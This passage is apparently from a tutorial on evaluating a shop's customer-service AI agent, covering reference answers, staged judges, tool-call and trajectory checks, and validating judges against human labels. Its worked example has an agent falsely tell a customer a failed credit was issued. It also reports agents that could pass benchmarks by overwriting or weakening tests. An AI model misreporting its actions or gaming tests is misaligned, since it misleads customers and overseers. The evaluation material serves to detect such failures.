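Outdated references can reverse a comparison. Suppose a shop extends card refunds from 30 to 45 days, which changes the right answer in 12 of 200 test cases. Only version B of the application has the new policy, and both versions score the same on the other cases. If nobody updates the references, A passes those 12 cases and B fails them, so B appears 6 percentage points behind when it should be 6 ahead. Storing the policy version with each reference lets the team find the affected cases. Each test case also needs a fixed date, because "you have 15 more days" is true on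 day 30 of a 45-day refund window but false on day 31.

If 10 of the 200 references are wrong and the judge follows them, an agent that answers every question correctly scores at most 95%, while an agent that makes the same 10 mistakes can score 100%. One way to find wrong references is to look for questions where several models agree with one another but not with the reference. The models may share a misconception, so someone still has to check the policy.

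### Several right answers and partly right ones

When a question has a few acceptable answers, the test case can list them all. It should specify whether the reply needs only one of them or all of them. For a faulty kettle, either a replacement or a refund might be acceptable, but a reply to a customer who returns two items needs to cover both items.

Some questions have too many right answers to list. If the customer asks for a time when a courier can collect the kettle, any free slot is correct, and code can check the proposed time against the calendar. Chandak and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, checking for a loop is easy, but deciding whether two drawings represent the same network can be hard.

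The SimpleQA prompt treats an incomplete answer differently if it acknowledges the gap. If the reference names two daughters, "Malia" alone is "incorrect", but naming Malia and admitting to not knowing the other is "not attempted". The shop could use this third label for replies that pass the customer to a human colleague, since those replies don't mislead anyone.

If some parts of an answer matter more than others, the team can list the required facts and grade each one, as with the checklists above. Word overlap is a poor substitute because a reply with the wrong deadline can share nearly all of its words with the reference.

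### Grading without a reference answer

Live requests arrive without references, but the shop can often compute one. Its policy depends on the number of days since delivery, which is in the order record:

```python
def allowed_remedy(days_since_delivery):
    if days_since_delivery <= 30:
        return "card refund"
    if days_since_delivery <= 60:
        return "store credit"
    return "none"
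```

The judge then only has to identify which remedy the reply offers, and code can compare that with the result.

Other requests need more judgment, such as those that depend on whether a scratch counts as damage. For these, the team can give the judge the policy and the order record and have it write its own answer before it sees the agent's reply. The judge's answer may be wrong, but the team can store it and check it, and a verdict is harder to check when the judge wrote no answer first. Judges without references mostly err by passing wrong answers, so reviewers should spend more of their time on the answers the judge passed.

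### Cheap checks first, then a judge

A staged evaluator runs an exact check and sends only the remaining cases to a judge:

```python
def grade(question, reply, case):
    if not case.reference_is_current:
        return unscored("update the reference")
    if normalize(reply) in [normalize(a) for a in case.accepted_answers]:
        return correct("exact match")
    return judge(question, reply, case.accepted_answers)
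```

This version is for questions where any one accepted answer is enough.

The first check must almost never pass a wrong answer, because answers that pass it aren't sent to the judge. Normalized exact match is strict enough, but the pattern for "30 days" would pass the answer with the invented rule for members.

Failing the first check shouldn't count against an answer. *StudyBench* (2026), a test of whether models can learn Olympiad-level skills from textbooks, checked answers with rules first, then used a language model to check those the rules rejected. The rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, or 11%. The language model accepted another 1,753, which raised the pass rate to 37%. The researchers assumed the 739 rule-based passes were correct and didn't check them.

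It also matters when the judge is called. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades answers to search questions by exact match and sends a miss to GPT-5.6 Luna only if the program has extracted an answer. Llama-3 70B's unreadable mathematics answers would never have reached such a judge. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead used their encoder only when the pattern found no answer. This gained only about two points on passage questions, because most errors came after extraction. The shop should send the judge every reply that doesn't pass the exact check.

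The judge reviews only rejected answers, so it can only raise the pass rate, and it may do so by accepting wrong answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined mathematics answers that a symbolic checker had rejected and GPT-5.5 had accepted. In about 68% of these cases, either the answer was correct but the checker couldn't handle it, or the reference was faulty. The judge seems to have been too lenient on the remaining third. The need for a second stage depends on the type of answer. The checker's errors affected about 8.7% of responses overall, but only 0.7% of those where the answer was a whole number.

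Staging saves little when the agent writes full messages. If exact match settled 10 of the shop's 200 replies, it would save between 10 cents and $1 per experiment at Langfuse's prices. The shop would save more if the agent also recorded its decision in fixed fields, such as remedy and deadline, which code could compare directly. The shop would then also need to check that the message agrees with those fields and that the agent issued the refund or credit.

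A team with heavier traffic can also put a decision model between the exact check and the main judge, as in JEV-as-a-Judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this on rubric grading with Jev. On six datasets, the combination cost 16% to 48% as much as the best text-generating judge alone and was 0.2 to 1.8 points less accurate. The figures may differ for checking answers against a reference.

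The result record should include the stage that produced each verdict, so that reviewers can sample from every stage and more easily compare versions. If version A uses stock phrases that match the reference and version B has more varied wording, more of B's correct replies go to the judge, which will wrongly fail some of them. Grading a sample of A's exact matches with the same judge would show how large that disadvantage is.

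## Scoring what an agent did

A reply can match the reference answer even though the agent never did what it promised. Suppose version B handles the kettle request on May 1, 45 days after delivery:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer(email="lee@example.com")` | Customer C-88 |
| 2 | `lookup_order(customer="C-88")` | Order 5123, kettle, $40, delivered March 17 |
| 3 | `get_policy()` | Card refund until day 30, store credit until day 60 |
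| 4 | `check_eligibility(order=5123)` | Store credit, $40 |
| 5 | `issue_credit(order=5123, amount=40)` | Error: service unavailable |
| 6 | `reply("I've added $40 in store credit to your account.")` | Sent |

The correctness judge passes the reply because store credit is the right remedy. But the credit service failed at step 5, and the shop's database shows no credit.

The full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is its trajectory. The team can evaluate four things about this one:

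| Object | What the evaluator reads | Evaluator | Labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | The database before and after, and the expected changes | Code | "as expected", "missing change", "unwanted change" | Passes an idle agent when no change was due |
| Final answer | The request, reply, reference answer and database changes | Judge | "correct", "incorrect", "false claim" | Accepts a claim because it can't see the database |
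| Tool calls | Each call with its arguments, and the results so far | Code, or a judge for free-text arguments | "valid", "invalid" | Rejects an unexpected but valid call |
| Trajectory | The request, the policy and every step | Judge | "sound", or "faulty" with a step number | Believes the agent's own account |

Here the state check returns "missing change", and the judge of the final answer returns "false claim" if its input includes the database changes. All the tool calls before the reply are valid because the agent chose the right tools and arguments. The trajectory judge should return "faulty, step 6". The agent didn't cause the service failure, but it should have tried again or told the customer.

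### The final state

To check the final state, the program gives each run a fresh copy of the database and compares that copy with the expected result after the run. It also needs the initial state, because a $40 credit in the account might have been there before the run.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist with three requirements for such comparisons. The check should accept every end state that a correct agent could reach, so the shop's check should ignore the credit's ID number and timestamp. It should also cover things that ought to stay the same, or it will pass an agent that credits the customer for the kettle but also cancels their other order. Finally, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by making a trivial change or none at all.

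τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, broke the last requirement. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wanted something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passed if the database stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks. Its 38% beat the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. The shop has the same problem with a request on day 70, when the right outcome is no payment. A crashed agent passes the state check, so the team also has to grade the reply.

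Some effects, such as a card refund through a payment company, occur outside the shop's database. *Claw-Eval* (2026) grades agents from the trajectory, a snapshot of the final environment, and logs of the requests that outside services received. If the acceptable end states are too varied to list, a judge can read the changes instead. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the judge receives a list of database changes and written criteria for completing the task.

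### Tool calls and other valid routes

Code can check most tool-call arguments. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk with a rule checker that lists every value in the request and the earlier tool results. If the agent looks up a product number that isn't on the list, the agent must have invented it. Other rules compare the refund with the authorized amount and require an eligibility check before any payment. Free-text arguments, such as the reason for a refund, need a judge.

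Checking the order of calls is harder. The simplest method compares the agent's calls with one expected sequence, here steps 1 to 5 above with a successful credit. Exact matching requires the same calls in the same order. Unordered matching requires the same calls, each the same number of times, in any order. Required-steps matching checks only for certain calls, here `lookup_order`, `check_eligibility` and `issue_credit`, and allows others.

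| What the agent does differently | Verdict the shop wants | Exact | Unordered | Required steps | Required steps and payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy before looking up the order | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tries the credit again after an error | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Skips the policy, which the eligibility check applies anyway | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
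| Issues the credit, then checks eligibility | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Issues the credit twice | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Exact matching fails every run that differs from the expected one, including the three good ones. Required-steps matching accepts all the valid routes but also lets through two bad payments. The last column adds two rules about payments:

```python
PAYMENTS = {"issue_credit", "issue_refund"}

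def check_calls(calls, required_steps):
    done = [call.name for call in calls if call.succeeded]
    for step in required_steps:
        if step not in done:
            return incorrect(f"{step} did not succeed")
    paid = [i for i, name in enumerate(done) if name in PAYMENTS]
    if len(paid) > 1:
        return incorrect("more than one payment")
    if paid and "check_eligibility" not in done[:paid[0]]:
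        return incorrect("payment before eligibility check")
    return correct("all rules met")
```

The function ignores calls that returned an error, so it fails version B's run above for the missing credit.

In Mohammadi's results, a rule that required a set sequence of tools caught all 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool, and it flagged none of the 100 correct scripted runs. But when a real agent produced 47 runs that passed the other rules, the sequence rule flagged 27 of them. These weren't necessarily all false alarms, because some of the runs may have skipped a step in the desk's written procedure. A team should decide which steps matter before it makes them compulsory.

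### What a judge misses when it reads only the reply

An agent can also reach the right outcome through a faulty process. If it refunds a kettle on day 10 without checking eligibility, the customer gets the correct refund and an accurate reply, but the same agent may also give a refund on day 70, when the purchase is no longer eligible.

Mohammadi tested whether judges notice such faults. A scripted agent produced correct runs, and a program changed one step in each and replayed the calls, so every fault had a known type and position. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the runs in two setups, one where it read only the request and the reply, and one where it read every step with instructions to check each. The table gives the share of runs it flagged as faulty.

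| Runs | Number | Rule checker | Judge with reply only | Judge with every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty step, right outcome, same reply | 125 | 60% | 43% | 100% |
| Wrong amount refunded, same reply | 75 | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Invented promise added to the reply | 50 | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| Stopped before acting | 50 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| No fault | 100 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge detected nothing in the rows where it scored 43% and 73%. The reply in those rows was identical to the one in the correct run, and the judge flagged the correct run just as often.

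The judge that read every step caught all 200 of those faults but missed most of the invented promises. The program chose from four promises. The judge flagged one of them every time but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. The shop should therefore have a separate judge compare the reply with the tool results.

Inserted faults are more clear-cut than an agent's own mistakes, and the results depend on which model does the judging. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same step-by-step instructions, flagged all 100 correct runs. The Qwen judge raised no false alarms, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live runs were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

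### Judges against human experts

For real agents, the labels have to come from people. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then tested 12 judges against their labels. No judge had a precision above 70%, meaning at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, found 83% of the successful runs.

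Judges made many errors because they trusted the agent. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart. The judge wrote in its explanation that the agent had bought it. Judges were also bad at spotting unwanted side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time, which is a good reason to use a database comparison instead.

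The judges' errors didn't cancel out when Lù and colleagues compared agents. These are the success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Benchmark's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

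The judge was too lenient with every agent and the rules were too strict, but both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher. A team using either evaluator to choose between two versions of an agent could therefore pick the worse one.

Studies with newer judges report higher agreement, though on different tasks. In *PAUSE* (2026), a benchmark of personal assistants, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 86.1% of easy runs and 84.7% of hard ones. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, reports 97.0% agreement on 100 runs. Cohen's κ, which like Scott's π corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94. The judge and annotators in *iPrefBench* applied the same list of specific criteria, which probably explains much of the agreement.

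In *iOSWorld* (2026), larger judge models agreed with people no better than smaller ones on 128 phone-agent runs, and GPT-5.4 did worse because it marked too many successful runs as failures. The type of question also affects how well judges do. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on narrow checks of coding agents, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment, but the judges struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions because they had to track every action through a long log.

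### Long runs and the first faulty step

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model acting as a judge could find each error in a recorded run and name its type, rather than just pass or fail the run. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs. The records of research tasks averaged about 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million. Three of the eight models couldn't fit the coding records into their input. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a location accuracy of 55% on research tasks and 24% on coding tasks. When it also had to get the type right, its scores were 18% and 5%. Scores on all the measures fell as the records got longer.

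Some records of agent runs were still too long for judge models in September 2026. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) sends a judge the whole record of a computer-use task in one request, and several models returned errors about its size or the number of images. The shop's runs are short, but the raw logs may contain a lot of formatting data. A program can remove this data but should keep every call, argument and result.

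Two common methods reduce how much the judge has to read. *DeFA* (2026) splits a long run into segments, then gives the judge a summary of each segment and the full text of only the suspicious steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, which has a language model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, checks each step against those rules, and passes the results to the judge.

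Researchers usually look for the decisive error, which *FALAT* (2026) defines as one whose correction would make the run succeed. If the agent opens the wrong order, notices, and opens the right one, that mistake isn't decisive. But a run can have several decisive errors. Suppose version A misreads the policy at step 3 as allowing card refunds until day 60, skips the eligibility check, and sends $40 to the card at step 4. Either reading the policy correctly or checking eligibility would have prevented the refund.

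Benchmarks settle such cases differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the earliest error that leads to the failure, which would be step 3. DeFA's judge picks the error that explains the failure most directly, which could well be step 4. When an agent stops too early, Mohammadi places the error at the last completed step, so a judge that names the missing next step gets no credit. Low accuracy at locating errors may therefore partly reflect the labeling convention.

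The shop can test a suspected step directly. A developer restores the database and conversation to just before that step, substitutes the correct action, and lets the agent continue. If the agent now usually succeeds over several runs, the step was decisive.

### Judges that can inspect files and run code

A judge with tools can look things up. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' recorded actions to restore the files, databases and documents the agents had left behind, then let judges inspect them. On 516 runs, which also included web searches, these judges had an average F1 score of 0.72, about 0.13 higher than judges that only read the record. F1 combines precision with the share of successes found, and a perfect score is 1. Shi and colleagues could afford to test only two models with tools, GPT-5 mini at low effort and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models may do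 better.

Access alone doesn't stop a judge from accepting the agent's claims. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in such judges, includes a prompt instructing the judge to treat a claim such as "8 tests passing" as unverified until it has rerun the tests. It also warns that passing tests don't prove the task is complete, because the agent may have weakened them.

The judge must not change what it is grading. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) forbids this in its prompt, but removing the judge's ability to make changes is safer. If the shop's judge could call `issue_credit`, it might create the credit it was looking for. A read-only copy of the database prevents that. For the kettle, a few lines of code can find the credit with less computation than any judge. A judge with tools is more useful for open-ended checks, such as whether the returns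 link leads to a working form for this order.

### When the outcome check is wrong

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they measured success. Some of the errors were large:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (coding) | Agents could overwrite the test files | 100% possible without solving anything |
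| KernelBench (graphics-chip code) | Tests varied the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use), browser tasks | Websites had changed since its release | 28 points too low for one agent |

The first flaw has a simple remedy. Claw-Eval adds its grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has stopped.

Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding agents, contains 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent solves one if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. That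 rate doesn't apply to the full benchmark because these problems weren't a random sample, but about 82 problems were flawed, which is at least 16% of the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features nobody had requested. For example, one set of tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

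Narrow tests also favor models that remember details from training. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

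### Grading whether a maintainer would accept the work

In *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the coding company Cognition takes a broader approach and assesses whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. Hidden tests check behavior, and ordinary commands check the build and style. Any new tests the agent writes must fail on the original, broken code. Code also limits which files the agent may change, and a language model reviews the quality of the patch. For some tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which would have let many of the fixes that lacked `get_annotation` pass.

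Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, while any other patch earns a weighted share of the remaining points. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has 43% more blockers than version 1.0, and its tasks require larger code changes. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models compared.

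The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. OpenAI might call a test for the second fix too wide, since the prompt doesn't mention that bug. Cognition considers the test fair if an agent could infer the requirement from the instructions and the existing code.

A similar disagreement could arise over narrow tests. In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed the right warnings but failed a blocker. It had sent the first line of each long warning through the required new function and the rest directly to the error stream. Both routes currently lead to the same place, so a user would see no difference. But a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere else, and the maintainer considered the split a reason to reject the patch.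 Outsiders can't easily check many of these decisions, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models won't train on them.

Before a task enters FrontierCode, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. The shop can do the same for each test case by running an agent that does nothing and replaying a correct run that succeeds in an unusual way, such as issuing the credit on the second attempt. If the idle agent passes or the correct run fails, the team should fix the check before using it on versions A and B.

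## Testing one evaluator against human labels

To measure how often the shop's correctness judge is wrong about ordinary replies, the team has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of those replies. Testing with an idle agent and an unusual but correct run can expose a broken check in minutes, but it doesn't measure this error rate.

### Collecting the labels

The shop randomly picks 300 past requests that are not in its dataset. Version A answers 150 and version B answers the other 150. A program computes each reference answer from the order record. Labeling only the replies that the judge marked as failing would miss every reply it wrongly passed.

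Two members of the support staff label every reply "correct" or "incorrect". They don't see the judge's verdict, each other's labels or which version of the application wrote the reply. They work from the policy and the order record, and ignore the reference answer. If a reference answer contains the wrong deadline, people who rely on it will make the same mistake as a judge that relies on it, and the judge will look accurate.

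Labeling every response twice is expensive, so some teams have a second person label only part of the sample. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labeled 320 chatbot responses, and a second expert labeled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels. For *Judge's Verdict*, by contrast, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had three people grade each of 1,994 answers. They first trained annotators on worked examples, gave them a pilot of 350 tasks, and kept those who reached 80% accuracy.

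The shop's staff should calculate how often they agreed before they discuss their differences, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything. Some differences are slips, such as a miscounted day, and others come from the rubric. If a reply offers store credit "until mid-May" and the deadline is May 16, one person may pass it and the other fail it, and both can defend their choice. The rubric then needs a rule about vague dates. A third person decides any cases they still disagree on.

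### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people also change their criteria while they label, which it calls criteria drift. The researchers watched nine practitioners write checks for a program that extracted well-known names from 100 tweets. The practitioners rated outputs as good or bad in a tool called EvalGen, which generated candidate checks and kept those that best matched the ratings.

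Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs they wanted to require only that most were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

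Grading outputs therefore requires criteria that people can discover only by grading. The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it can't show how common drift is or when it stops. The researchers doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs.

The shop can plan for drift by labeling in two rounds. The staff label 100 replies, settle the rubric, and recheck those 100 against the final wording before labeling the other 200. If they skipped the recheck, the early and late labels would follow different rules, and some of the judge's apparent errors would be the staff's. If version B later makes a new kind of mistake, the rubric may have to change again, and the staff would then have to redo the affected labels.

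### Tuning on one part, measuring on the rest

The team uses the first 100 replies to improve the judge. It reads every case where the judge and the staff disagree, edits the prompt, and runs the judge again. Any worked examples in the prompt also come from these 100. When the team is satisfied, it runs the judge once on the other 200 and reports that result.

The result on the first 100 replies would overstate agreement with people, since the team chose the prompt that did best on them. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts that would each agree with people 84% of the time in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 91% on 100 replies by luck. Similar prompts make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but the bias is always upward. For the same reason, if the team dislikes the result on the 200 replies and edits the prompt again, it needs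 new replies for the next measurement.

A team that can collect only a few dozen labels may want to choose the replies more carefully. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the judge agrees with several other models on each one. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, this cut the average error in estimating a judge's reliability by 18.7% compared with a single random sample. The tests covered correlation-type measures for graded scores, but the shop needs measures for two labels. The usual confidence intervals also assume a random sample, so the shop's 200 replies should stay random.

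### One table and five measures

Of the 200 replies, the staff label 140 correct and 60 incorrect. The judge passes 126 of the correct replies and 18 of the incorrect ones.

| | Judge: "correct" | Judge: "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: "correct" | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Staff: "incorrect" | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts:

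| Measure | Calculation | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (126 + 42) ÷ 200 | 0.84 | Which kind of error the judge makes |
| Sensitivity | 126 ÷ 140 | 0.90 | Every wrong pass |
| Specificity | 42 ÷ 60 | 0.70 | Every wrong failure |
| Youden's J | 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 | 0.60 | Which error is more common |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.84 − 0.588) ÷ (1 − 0.588) | 0.61 | How much it depends on the mix of replies |

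Agreement of 84% sounds good until one compares it with a judge that passes everything, which would agree with the staff on 70% of these replies. Kappa makes a similar comparison. It starts from the agreement that two raters would reach if they gave out labels at their usual rates but without regard to the reply. The staff call 70% of replies correct and the judge calls 72% correct, so they would agree by chance on 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.588 of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

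κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which makes it 0 for any judge that passes replies at random, whatever its pass rate. For example, a judge that passes 80% of replies at random passes 80% of the correct ones and fails 20% of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. J also equals the judge's pass rate on correct replies minus its pass rate on incorrect ones, here 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A team later needs this difference to correct a measured pass rate for the judge's errors.

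*Who Validates the Validators?* scores a set of checks by the harmonic mean of the share of bad outputs they catch and the share of good outputs they pass. The harmonic mean is an average that leans toward the smaller number. On summaries of medical calls, EvalGen's checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and passed 90% of the good ones, for a score of 48%. A coin flip would score 50%. J, the sum of the two shares minus 1, better reflects the checks' value, since it is 0.23 for the checks and 0 for the coin flip.

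J treats the two errors as equally bad. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 would also have a J of 0.60. The shop would probably prefer that judge, since a wrong pass can hide a forbidden $40 refund, while a wrong failure takes up a few minutes of a developer's time. The team should always report sensitivity and specificity.

Kappa and agreement also change when the agent does, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the agent improves until 95% of its replies are correct, and the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70:

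| | 70% of replies correct | 95% of replies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of "incorrect" verdicts that are right | 42 of 56 | 7 of 26 |

Agreement rises and kappa falls by almost half, though the judge is no better or worse. Developers will notice the last row most, because most of the reported failures they open will now be false alarms.

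The specificity of 0.70 is based on only 60 incorrect replies. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.57 to 0.80 by the Wilson method, which suits proportions from small samples. The judge could therefore be missing anywhere from one in five incorrect replies to more than two in five. Sensitivity, based on 140 correct replies, has an interval of 0.84 to 0.94. Narrowing the specificity interval to roughly five points either way would take about 320 incorrect replies, and the shop would have to label more than 1,000 randomly chosen replies to find that many.

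### Raw agreement and kappa among 21 judges

Published agreement figures need the same scrutiny because chance agreement can inflate them. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. In every task, the judge chose between two responses. On MT-Bench, where people had labeled each pair as a win for one response or a tie, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement and warns that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

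Chance agreement alone can't explain a gap that large. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With three, chance agreement falls to one third and kappa rises to 0.78. The gap probably arises because the two figures cover different pairs. The paper's raw agreement excludes every pair that people called a tie, while its kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 means the judge agrees with people on about 65% of all pairs. Agreement among Zheng and colleagues' human experts also fell sharply on this benchmark when ties were included.

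RewardBench, which has no ties, supports this reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the human labels and had a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that the two-label formula gives. It is still sound to report kappa next to raw agreement, but more than half of the gap on MT-Bench probably comes from the ties.

The study also shows why the shop can't rely on a judge's accuracy on someone else's benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a response is objectively correct.

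### Grading against a reference

Han and colleagues' task is much closer to the shop's. Their 54 models compared answers from document-search systems with reference answers and gave no credit, half credit or full credit. The annotators did the same, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801.

The paper's main lesson is that correlation, the usual measure for judges that return scores, shows whether a judge's scores rise and fall with people's, but not whether they match. Han and colleagues describe a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with people's but a kappa of only 0.45. A team that accepts only answers scoring above a fixed threshold would reject many good ones.

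Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. Size did not reliably predict agreement, since Llama 3 70B had a kappa of 0.811 and the newer Llama 3.1 405B had 0.790. The paper calls four models "super-consistent" because they agreed with the annotators unusually well. That label needs some caution, because the best of the four had a kappa of 0.813, barely above the human 0.801, and the test compares each model with the spread of only three human pairs.

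### Position and length

A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be biased. Norman and colleagues ran each test several times and also swapped the order of the two responses. They measured position bias as how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, and a position bias of 19 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro's position bias was only 0.2 points, so the problem depends heavily on the model. The researchers had switched off or limited the models' reasoning, which may have affected the results.

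The shop's correctness judge reads one reply at a time, so it can't favor the first of two responses, but its verdicts may still depend on the order of the reply and the reference answer in its prompt, or on the order of the labels. Han and colleagues guarded against this by asking each judge twice, with the two texts swapped the second time, and averaging the scores. The shop can swap the order on its 100 tuning replies and count how many verdicts change.

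Length had very little effect on the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. The correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, whereas studies from 2023 had found substantial effects. They caution that they used one pairwise prompt and that judges may behave differently with other rubrics. A developer can easily test for this directly by adding two polite but empty sentences to 30 incorrect replies and checking whether the judge starts to pass any of them.

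### Self-preference

A judge may also favor text that its own model wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using pass/fail verdicts on criteria that code can check. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge's own model had written it. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

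Some of a judge's apparent favoritism toward its own answers may be uncertainty. A model's wrong answers come from questions that are hard for it, so its judgments of anyone's answers to those questions will be uncertain too. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by having each judge also assess another model's equally poor answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. Gemma 2 9B did show favoritism on open-ended questions, giving its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, about 23 points more than it gave others'. When the researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

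Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had produced a text. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to texts labeled as their own and lower scores to texts labeled as another's, regardless of who had produced them.

The shop should therefore keep model names out of the judge's prompt, as it already does with version names. If version B runs on the same model as the judge and version A doesn't, the team should also compare what share of each version's incorrect replies the judge passed. With about 30 incorrect replies per version, the team could detect only a large difference.

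### Asking the same judge again

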